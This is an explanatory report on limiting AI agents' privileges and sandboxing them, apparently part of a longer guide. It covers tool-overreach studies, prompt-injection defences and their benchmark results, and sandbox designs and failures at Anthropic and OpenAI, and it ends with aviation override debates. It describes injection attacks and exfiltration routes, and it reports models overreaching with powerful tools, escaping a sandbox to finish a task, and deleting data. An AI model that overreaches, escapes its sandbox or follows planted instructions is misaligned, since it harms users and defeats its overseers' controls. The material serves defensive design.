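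Instead of restricting permissions, a company might offer the agent every tool and rely on it to choose the least powerful one that will do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, such as an administrator's override, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to an ordinary tool always returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted an agent as overreaching if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

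Six of the models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Overreach became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The token search in Anthropic's log also followed a failure.

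Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce overreaching. One such method cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of overreaching rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating reduced overreaching, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to stay with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of overreaching fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

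These rates don't show how often agents overreach in normal use, because the ordinary tools always failed first and the powerful ones always worked. The special training used the same pattern of one failure followed by success, so the models may partly have learned to expect it. Even so, the trained model overreached in more than a quarter of scenarios. Removing the powerful tools prevents such overreach however the model behaves, but someone has to know in advance that the task won't need them.

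### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

As the GitLab example showed, a developer can't fix an agent's permissions in advance, because the permissions it needs depend on what the user asks for. The agent needs a tool for sending email when the user says "email Alice an update", but when the user wants a summary of unread messages, that tool is a way to leak data. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy permissive enough for every task won't stop attacks, while one written for a single task is too restrictive for any other.

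The user's request may also leave out what the task needs. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice has listed in her weekly email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarise the inbox and post the summary to Slack. One of the messages it then reads contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox elsewhere. Following either Alice's list or the attacker's instruction requires access that the agent didn't have at the start, and both arrive as text in an email.

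In response to this problem, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend building agents that can do less in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

### Fixed rules, model-written rules and separated data

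A fixed policy suits an agent with one recurring job. Only the names and dates in Lena's rules change from trip to trip, so a developer can write and test the rules once, then reuse them. If every call goes through the check, no call outside the rules will run. Researchers commonly test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which testers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), two written policies each reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to below 1%.

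An assistant that handles varied requests needs a different policy for each one, and Progent has a model write it. The model drafts the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside material, and proposes updates as the agent works. If the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, which is a program that settles such logical questions exactly, compares the two policies, so an attacker who fools the policy-writing model can't disguise an expansion as a narrowing.

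If the expense system numbers Lena's new report 4417, limiting the `add_line` tool to that report narrows the agent's permissions. If the hotel receipt turns out to be on the shared drive, the agent needs a tool for reading files, and somebody has to approve that expansion. Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver will decide well.

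A different approach is to keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this to some degree.

| Design | How it works | What hidden instructions can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
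| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the document they are in misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model has the tools and another reads the text; the first handles the results without seeing them | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program first, which then runs on the outside data | Corrupt the data that the program passes on |
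| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model sees the results | Act through the results, because the design removes only the user's text |

CaMeL is the best-known system of the fifth kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the outside data. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. For Lena, the program would search her mailbox, have the quarantined model extract the date and amount from each receipt, add the lines and submit the report. A malicious receipt could affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it could not add a step that forwards email.

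That guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not what data goes into them. CaMeL can enforce further policies on the data when the program calls a tool, for example by refusing to email private information to someone who has no right to read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with these policies switched off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

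The same reruns exposed a gap in the guarantee about actions. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that looped through the file and had a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could call any of them. A plan protects the user only if it leaves out the actions an attacker wants, and the model can't rule out actions in advance when the user asks it to do whatever a document says.

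The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions.

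Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a company can apply before choosing any of these systems. It names three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent should have at most two of them in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Lena's agent has all three, and its input is untrustworthy because anyone can send her a receipt. The company could meet the rule by having one agent read receipts and return only dates and amounts, while another files the report without seeing the original text.

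The rule gives no guarantee like CaMeL's or Progent's. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a public website has only two of the properties, but a stranger could still get it to deface the site. The rule is useful mainly for finding designs that need more protection.

### What the limits cost in finished tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second set of tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

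In these runs, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not Progent's guarantee. With GPT-4o's first policy and no updates, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Other researchers have found larger drawbacks. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL and Progent with their own system, which checks each action against policies that a model drafts and people review before deployment. They used four models: Qwen3.6-flash, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the older GPT-4o mini. They also tested the systems on AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks that require the agent to follow some legitimate instructions from outside material. The ranges below cover the four models, and "tasks"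 means tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1–6.9% | 65.3–87.8% | 3.6–11.1% | 46.7–76.7% |
| Progent | 0–0.8% | 38.8–81.6% | 1.1–2.9% | 3.3–21.7% |
| CaMeL | 0–0.2% | 18.4–30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ActGov | 0% | 61.2–75.5% | 0.4–0.7% | 43.3–66.7% |

ActGov had an advantage here because its developers built its policies from one half of each collection, including the attacks, and tested it on the other half. CaMeL failed completely on AgentDyn partly because it writes its program in advance, so the program can't include steps that the agent learns about later. The way the researchers adapted CaMeL to the test may also have contributed. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, and Peters-Gill and colleagues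 got reasonable results only after adding exact descriptions of what each tool returns.

Another team, also testing a rival system, reported results that support the AgentDojo figures. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while Progent completed 59. CaMeL reduced task completion less in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on 112 multi-step professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These runs used no data policies, so they understate how much full protection would reduce task completion.

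Smaller changes can reduce task completion less. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) describes a gate that required a recorded confirmation from the user, together with limits on each tool's inputs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this defence cut successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5%, but it also lowered task completion from 86.6% to 79.7%. The limits in *Bounded Agents* (2026) lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion by a similar amount, 8.6 points in interactive use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that blocked every AgentDojo attack except one, while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL. The test counted that attack as successful because the agent quoted a planted review recommending another hotel, although it booked the right one.

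Newer models resist these planted instructions much better, even without any limits. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Because the test repeats known attacks, these results don't show that a company using GPT-5.5 would lose capability for nothing by adding limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large trials.

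Yin shows why two defences with the same score can differ in what they protect against. In his simulated test, a warning in the prompt plus a keyword filter stopped every attack, and so did the confirmation gate with input limits. However, the first pair also blocked all 20 harmless tasks, while the second blocked none. With the gate in place, the model still proposed the malicious action in about half of all cases, but the gate stopped it each time because an attacker couldn't write to the record of confirmations. The warning worked only when the model followed it. With input limits alone, 6.7% of attacks succeeded by using permitted values, and 20% did once the attacker adapted. Yin built both pairs himself, so the comparison is better evidence about how the defences work than about which products to buy.

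These benchmarks all measure attacks, but the agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage without an attacker. Permission limits also protect against such accidents, so the benchmarks understate the benefit of the limits while fully counting the tasks that the limits leave unfinished.

### Granting access at the moment of need

The main objection to least privilege for agents is that nobody can foresee their tasks, so any policy strict enough to help will block useful work, and will block more of it as the company changes. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on tasks they were not made for. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks under policies built on AgentDyn, but only 10.0% under policies built on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo's tasks, the share fell from 75.5% under AgentDojo policies to 22.4% under AgentDyn policies. No attacks succeeded under the mismatched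 policies, because they blocked nearly everything unfamiliar. A company that switches to a new expense system could see a similar drop in completed tasks, and its staff would then be tempted to turn the policy off.

The usual reply is to grant access when the need arises, so nobody has to predict it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies this to the list of tools the model sees. An agent that has to answer a colleague's email starts with tools for searching and reading. The tool for sending appears only when sending is the next step towards the goal and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the system withholds risky tools and asks for help.

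Their method also looks for safer routes to the goal. It gives each route a score, the number of steps plus λ times the sum of the risk penalties, and takes the route with the lowest score. Reading has a penalty of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or outside action 4. A safe route therefore wins over a shorter one with a single high-risk tool when

λ > (steps in the safe route − steps in the risky route) / 4

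The method chooses a safe route that is five steps longer only if λ exceeds 1.25. Setting λ too low made the agent less useful but no less safe. At λ = 0.5, the method picked risky shortcuts, the gate then withheld the tool, and the agent failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. At λ = 2, the agent completed all of those tasks.

Iyer and Babu tested seven models, with 240 attacked runs for each. When the system chose which tools to show the models by need but not by risk, they made the attacker's call in 25% of runs. With the full method, they never did. The 25% reflects the test's design, because a quarter of the tasks had a risky shortcut. The tasks were synthetic, and people had labelled every tool with its risk and requirements. A company would have to label its own tools and keep the labels up to date. The protection also failed when planted text could forge the authorisation.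 Lena's approval therefore has to come from a button in the company's own software, and the words "approved by Lena" in a document must not count.

Granting access this way requires a person or a rule to decide each time, though this may happen less often than the objection suggests. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The share is probably higher on tasks like AgentDyn's, where more of the agent's needs emerge during the task. Least privilege therefore takes the least effort for agents with a narrow, repeated job, and the most for the general assistants whose mistakes are hardest to predict.

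### Agents with a command line

Rules about tools and inputs work best when each tool does one thing. A coding agent often has a command line, a single tool that accepts almost any instruction, so the same deletion can be written in many ways. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested how far rules can control such an agent on Windows. The test had 313 cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 117 disguised attacks that could run. The disguises included using Windows' short file names and deleting a file through Python.

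With no checks, 98.3% of the disguised attacks succeeded. Rules that matched the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%. The full set of controls, in which the agent could also state the operation and file path separately, reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox enforced by the operating system reduced it to 7.7% in simulation. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, though not always the ones the simulation had predicted.

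Jing also tested three current models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, whose only protection was an instruction to get approval before doing anything dangerous. By his count, they let through 89.8% to 100% of a sample of disguised attacks. This count is harsh because it includes cases where a model followed the instruction and asked for approval. Jing counted these as failures because an unattended agent might approve its own request.

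The test also revealed two faults in how the system handled approvals. At first it approved a description of the action, so an attacker could swap the file between approval and execution. In a trial with real files, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes that would run, and none of the seven swaps worked. Approvals were also reusable, and making each valid only once raised the share of replayed approvals blocked from 77.8% to 100%. The short-lived credential for Lena's agent needs the same protection against reuse, since an hour is long enough to use it twice.

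The complete system refused 6 of the 54 harmless tasks, a false-denial rate of 11.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 22%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, not the permission rules. Jing traces them to the rules letting the agent write to both its workspace and the temporary folder, while the sandbox let it write only to its working folder. A company that uses both could avoid such refusals by configuring the rules and the sandbox from the same list of folders.

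## Enclosing the agent in a sandbox

The sandbox in Jing's tests stopped most of the disguised commands that had got past his other controls. An agent can write a deletion command in many ways, but each one ends in a request to the operating system to delete a file. A sandbox restricts that request, so nobody has to list the agent's possible commands in advance.

### What a sandbox enforces

A coding agent's software starts a new process (a running program) for each command the model writes. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI confines its coding agent, Codex. The operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them. If the billing agent runs a test script that starts Python, and Python starts Git, all three have the same limits. macOS has a built-in tool for this, Seatbelt.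 On Linux, developers often use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own restricted view of the computer's files, network and other processes.

The file limits restrict which folders a command can write to and, less often, which it can read. The sandbox usually also blocks direct network access, so connections have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of allowed ones.

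The proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a proxy that adds the key for an outside service to each outgoing request, so the key never enters the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for the cloud version of Claude Code. Git runs inside the sandbox with a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real one after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch.

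Sandboxes built with Seatbelt or bubblewrap share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that carries out programs' requests, so a flaw in the kernel may let the agent escape. Containers, which package a program with its own files and settings, normally share the kernel too. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and Anthropic's documentation rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) also treats containers as the weaker boundary, citing known vulnerabilities even in carefully restricted ones. Its sandbox uses containers only when the agent needs the graphics processor, which is awkward to share with a virtual machine.

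Checking which parts of an agent the sandbox encloses is also important. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers only shell commands. The tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. If the billing agent reaches the database through such a server, this sandbox does not protect the invoices. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine would enclose the server too, but the agent could still overwrite invoices if its credential allows it.

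### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Suppose the billing agent reads a bug report in which an attacker has hidden instructions to steal passwords. If the sandbox limits only where the agent can write files, the agent can read the developer's SSH key, which logs her in to the company's servers, and send it to the attacker. If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent can't send the key. But it can add a command to her terminal's startup file, and the next time she opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox and can send the key. With both limits, the agent can't send the key or change the startup file.

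Some files inside the project folder create the same problem because other programs run them later. For example, Git can run scripts stored in a project's `.git` folder. Codex keeps that folder read-only even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. Zed, a code editor, doesn't let its agent ask for an exception. This is inconvenient because saving a commit also writes to `.git`.

### Three designs at Anthropic

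In its May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic compared the enclosures it had built for three products.

| Design | Product | Blast radius | Cost | Demand on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a server | claude.ai, when it runs code | The container, which lasts for one session | Starting the container; no access to the user's files | None |
| Operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | The project folder on the user's machine | Little delay | Must understand shell commands |
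| Local virtual machine | Claude Cowork | The folder that the user shares | Starting a full virtual machine | No need to judge commands |

The server container protects the user's computer best, because nothing runs on that computer, but it gives Claude the least to work with. It uses gVisor, a container system that puts an extra protective layer between the program and the host's kernel. Anthropic's main security work for this product was protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

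Claude Code and Cowork both have to work with files on the user's machine, but Anthropic sandboxed them differently because they have different users. Developers can usually read a shell command and judge its risk, so Anthropic at first relied on approval prompts for Claude Code and added the sandbox later. Cowork does office work for people who often can't judge a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on. On the host, Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's own settings. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or let Claude write but not delete.

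The comparison is too favorable to Claude Code. Its sandbox limits writing to the project folder, temporary files and any folders the user adds. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read most of the machine, including the files that hold SSH keys and cloud passwords. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. The sandbox is off by default, and without it a command can do whatever the user can. A company that wants the small blast radius in the table therefore has to turn the sandbox on and list the files and secrets that commands may not read.

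### OpenAI's Codex

Codex is stricter by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, on a developer's machine it can write only in the current workspace and has no network access unless the user allows it. Like Claude Code, it can read files almost anywhere.

OpenAI's cloud version splits the work into two stages. The setup stage has network access and the project's passwords to install the software the project needs. The system then removes the passwords, and the agent starts work offline by default. If the agent later follows planted instructions, it can't access those passwords and usually has no network connection for sending data out.

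*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, rated Codex's sandbox as the most serious effort of the group. It described Claude Code's as optional and listed none for Mistral Vibe. Two coding agents with equally good models can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they can do under their default settings.

### Fewer interruptions inside a firm boundary

A firm sandbox boundary can let an agent work more autonomously. A developer has to check each command mainly because it could affect anything on her machine. If the sandbox limits any damage to a project folder she can restore, most commands no longer need her attention. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should also make developers less likely to approve commands without paying attention.

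Other developers had the same motive. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over detailed lists of permitted commands so that its agent could finish tasks with fewer interruptions. Codex asks for permission only when it needs to go outside its sandbox. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall so that Claude Code can run unattended without prompts. For such runs, Anthropic advises enclosing the whole agent, because sandboxing only its shell commands isn't enough.

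The 84% figure comes from the company that makes the product. It measures interruptions, not accidents, and doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better. A sandbox also lets mistakes inside the boundary go ahead without a prompt. If the billing agent's faulty script works on a file in the project folder, it can overwrite the file without the developer's approval. For this reason, Codex recommends letting the agent edit freely only in folders under version control, and suggests read-only access elsewhere. Restriction protects everything outside the folder, and the developer relies on recovery for the files inside it.

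### How boundaries have failed

Anthropic has been unusually open about failures of its own boundaries. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of similar flaws in Claude Code. When a developer opened a project, Claude Code processed some of the project's contents before asking whether she trusted the folder. In the simplest case, the project's settings could make Claude Code run a program at startup. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs any of the project's configuration.

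Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved addresses, but these had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. Outsiders showed that instructions hidden in a file could get Claude to upload the user's documents through that service to someone else's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

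Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing an address gives the agent access to everything the site at that address can do. In the PocketOS case, a sandbox without network access would have kept the agent from deleting the volume. But if PocketOS had allowed Railway's address so that the agent could deploy code, the deletion would still have gone through.

A list of approved addresses also works only if the proxy can identify a connection's actual destination. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026 Claude Code's proxy relied on the site name given by the program and didn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code in the sandbox might be able to reach sites that weren't on the list. The documentation advises companies that need stronger protection to install their own proxy that decrypts and checks traffic.

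Another failure shows why good judgement by the model isn't enough. In February 2026, as part of a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. The engineers think a human contractor would have done the same, and that only limits on file and network access can prevent such a leak. Yet Claude Code's sandbox leaves cloud passwords readable by default, so only the network limit can stop them from being sent out.

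The components Anthropic built itself caused the most trouble, while established ones held up, including the virtual machine software, gVisor and a Linux filter on programs' requests to the kernel. Wiesen reports a similar experience at OpenAI. Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined the team in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Windows' own tools were unsuitable. One isolates apps whose exact needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's aren't. Another is a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include this feature.

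OpenAI's first version therefore blocked network access by changing settings that ordinary programs check before connecting. Any program that ignored the settings could still connect. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account and uses the system firewall to block that account's outbound traffic.

Two companies' accounts of their own products are a small sample, and established parts have flaws too, as known container vulnerabilities show. Still, a plausible explanation for the pattern is that attackers have been testing the established parts for years and have done little testing of the new ones.

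No current sandbox seems to stop everything. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes, including Claude Code's and two of the firm's own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, though the testers found each one better than no sandbox. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Buyers often can't check a product's weak points because sandbox makers rarely document them thoroughly, as Willison (2026) complains.

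### Upkeep and tasks that need the network

Sandboxes add little waiting time. *Airlock* (2026) reports tests of a new sandbox on a set of agent tasks. With the sandbox, the time spent running tools and other software rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. But the user's total wait rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls took up more than 70% of that wait.

The larger drawback is upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. If the billing agent has to install a package, the developer must first allow access to the site that supplies it. Some programs don't work inside a sandbox at all. As of May 2026, Docker, which developers use to run containers, had to run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Setting up OpenAI's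 Windows sandbox requires administrator rights and creates two extra user accounts on the machine.

Companies can reduce the upkeep by sorting addresses in advance. OpenAI (2026) says that when its own staff use Codex, it allows expected addresses, blocks some that it doesn't want Codex to reach, and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. This brings back some approval prompts, but only for connections that nobody has considered yet.

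Upkeep also matters because people and products work around a sandbox that gets in the way. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user then has to judge an individual command, which the sandbox was meant to avoid, and may be inclined to approve it because the agent is stuck. An administrator can turn this option off. As of May 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. A user who missed the warning would have wrongly believed the agent was enclosed. Administrators could make Claude Code refuse to run commands instead, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

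### Isolation and visibility

Many companies run security software on every computer to watch for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine shuts this software out, so the software can detect only a single process on the host, not what Claude is doing inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A stronger enclosure can therefore make it harder for people to notice trouble and step in.

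OpenAI's experience suggests that a lighter sandbox avoids some of this conflict. Codex runs its commands directly on the developer's machine, so ordinary security software can still raise an alert about them. The alert may show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. To find out why, OpenAI's security staff use Codex's logs, which record what the user asked for, which actions someone approved, what the tools returned and which connections the proxy blocked. An AI system reads these logs first, and staff review its analysis to separate honest mistakes from real incidents. A company that chooses a virtual machine needs such logs even more.

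### Why Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran its agent loop (the software that calls the model and carries out its tool calls) inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could exempt a command from the sandbox. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. A persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can get that process to run a command without protection.

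This design proved unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. Its engineers say the security impact was minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and addresses that code can reach.

Willison also chose to run only the agent's commands inside the sandbox, but for other reasons. An agent running inside its sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and he finds the boundary easier to define and audit when the agent stays outside.

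Anthropic also moved Cowork's local Model Context Protocol servers from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were harder to audit and tended to break when it updated, and some needed to reach databases and other programs on the host. Cowork now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. If a user connects Cowork to a local database through one of these servers, the virtual machine does not limit what the server can do to the database.

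## Deciding who may lift a limit

A limit will eventually block something that the company wants done. The billing agent's sandbox may block a site that supplies a package the agent needs, or a cap on changed rows may stop a correction that the finance team has already checked. The work stops if nobody can make an exception, but if anyone can, somebody in a hurry will lift the limit. Aircraft makers face the same problem and have disagreed for decades about whether a pilot should be able to overrule the aircraft's computers.

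### Hard limits on Airbus, soft limits on Boeing

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The software can therefore block a pilot's command. Envelope protection software keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely. One protection limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle is too steep. Another limits the load on the structure. In a 2.5 g pull-up, for example, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.

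Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, describes how the two makers treat that figure. Airbus sets a hard limit, so the computers stop at 2.5 g however far the pilot pulls back. Boeing's 777 has a soft limit, so warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past 2.5 g. The structure has a 50% safety margin and should withstand about 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 g, but only the 777 lets the pilot use that margin.

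The difference reflects the design of the control software as well as trust in pilots. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed its pilot has set. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, explain that Airbus's software removes this tendency, so Airbus needed the protections to reach the safety level regulators require. Boeing's software recreates the tendency.

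Evans reports a disagreement between two men about the hard limit. One was Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. He argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to risk damaging the aircraft, since the crash would damage it more. He proposed an override button on the stick that would raise the limit to 3 g at the first press and 3.5 g at the second. He pointed out that Airbus's own software has a mode for abnormal attitudes, so its designers evidently expect that an aircraft may sometimes leave the envelope. Other manufacturers already offered overrides. On the 777, for example, one protected switch gives the pilot direct control.

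John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that the hard limit helps the pilot facing the mountain. She can pull the stick all the way back without thinking about the limits, and the computers find the best angle, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. He said an aircraft flown this way loses less height than one whose pilot has to find the limit by hand. An extra half g could also turn an approaching stall into an actual stall. Airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers, and Lauber said there was no data to base training for the button on.

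Lauber conceded that there are probably emergencies the designers didn't foresee. The two men disagreed instead about whether these emergencies are common enough, and pilots skilled enough at handling them, for the benefits of an override to outweigh the harm it would do in ordinary emergencies.

### The dive of 1985

Pilots on Rogers's side cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g during the dive and landed safely in San Francisco. These pilots say this shows that a crew may need more than 2.5 g to survive. The 747's autopilot had held altitude as the aircraft's speed fell, however, and Lauber said an Airbus A340 would have given up altitude to keep its speed, so the dive would never have started.

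The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how one of the four engines lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot countered the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further and further left, until the wheel would go no further. The captain, preoccupied with the engine, didn't use the rudder. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the aircraft was already rolling to the right, and it fell to 9,500 feet before he stabilised it. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two of the 274 people on board.

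The NTSB blamed the captain's failure to watch his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This supports Lauber's point about prevention, though nobody has flown an A340 through the same failure. The flight data also weaken the argument for an override. The two peaks, 4.8 g and 5.1 g, came at about 30,600 and 19,100 feet, while the disoriented crew was still in cloud. The second pull slowed the descent, but the aircraft's recorded airspeed then fell to between 54 and 110 knots, well below its normal stall speed of about 155. The captain regained control only after he saw the horizon at about 11,000 feet. The crew may have needed more than 2.5 g at some point, but the record doesn't show it.

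### Limits that acted on false data

Later incidents showed that a protection can override the pilot because of a wrong sensor reading, a problem the 2.5 g argument had largely missed.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the computers responded to false angles of attack by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw unbelted passengers to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The software could normally ignore a false reading, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. An override would hardly have helped with the first plunge, because no pilot could have diagnosed the fault in time. A second, milder plunge came nearly three minutes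 later, and a crew that knew the cause might have prevented it.

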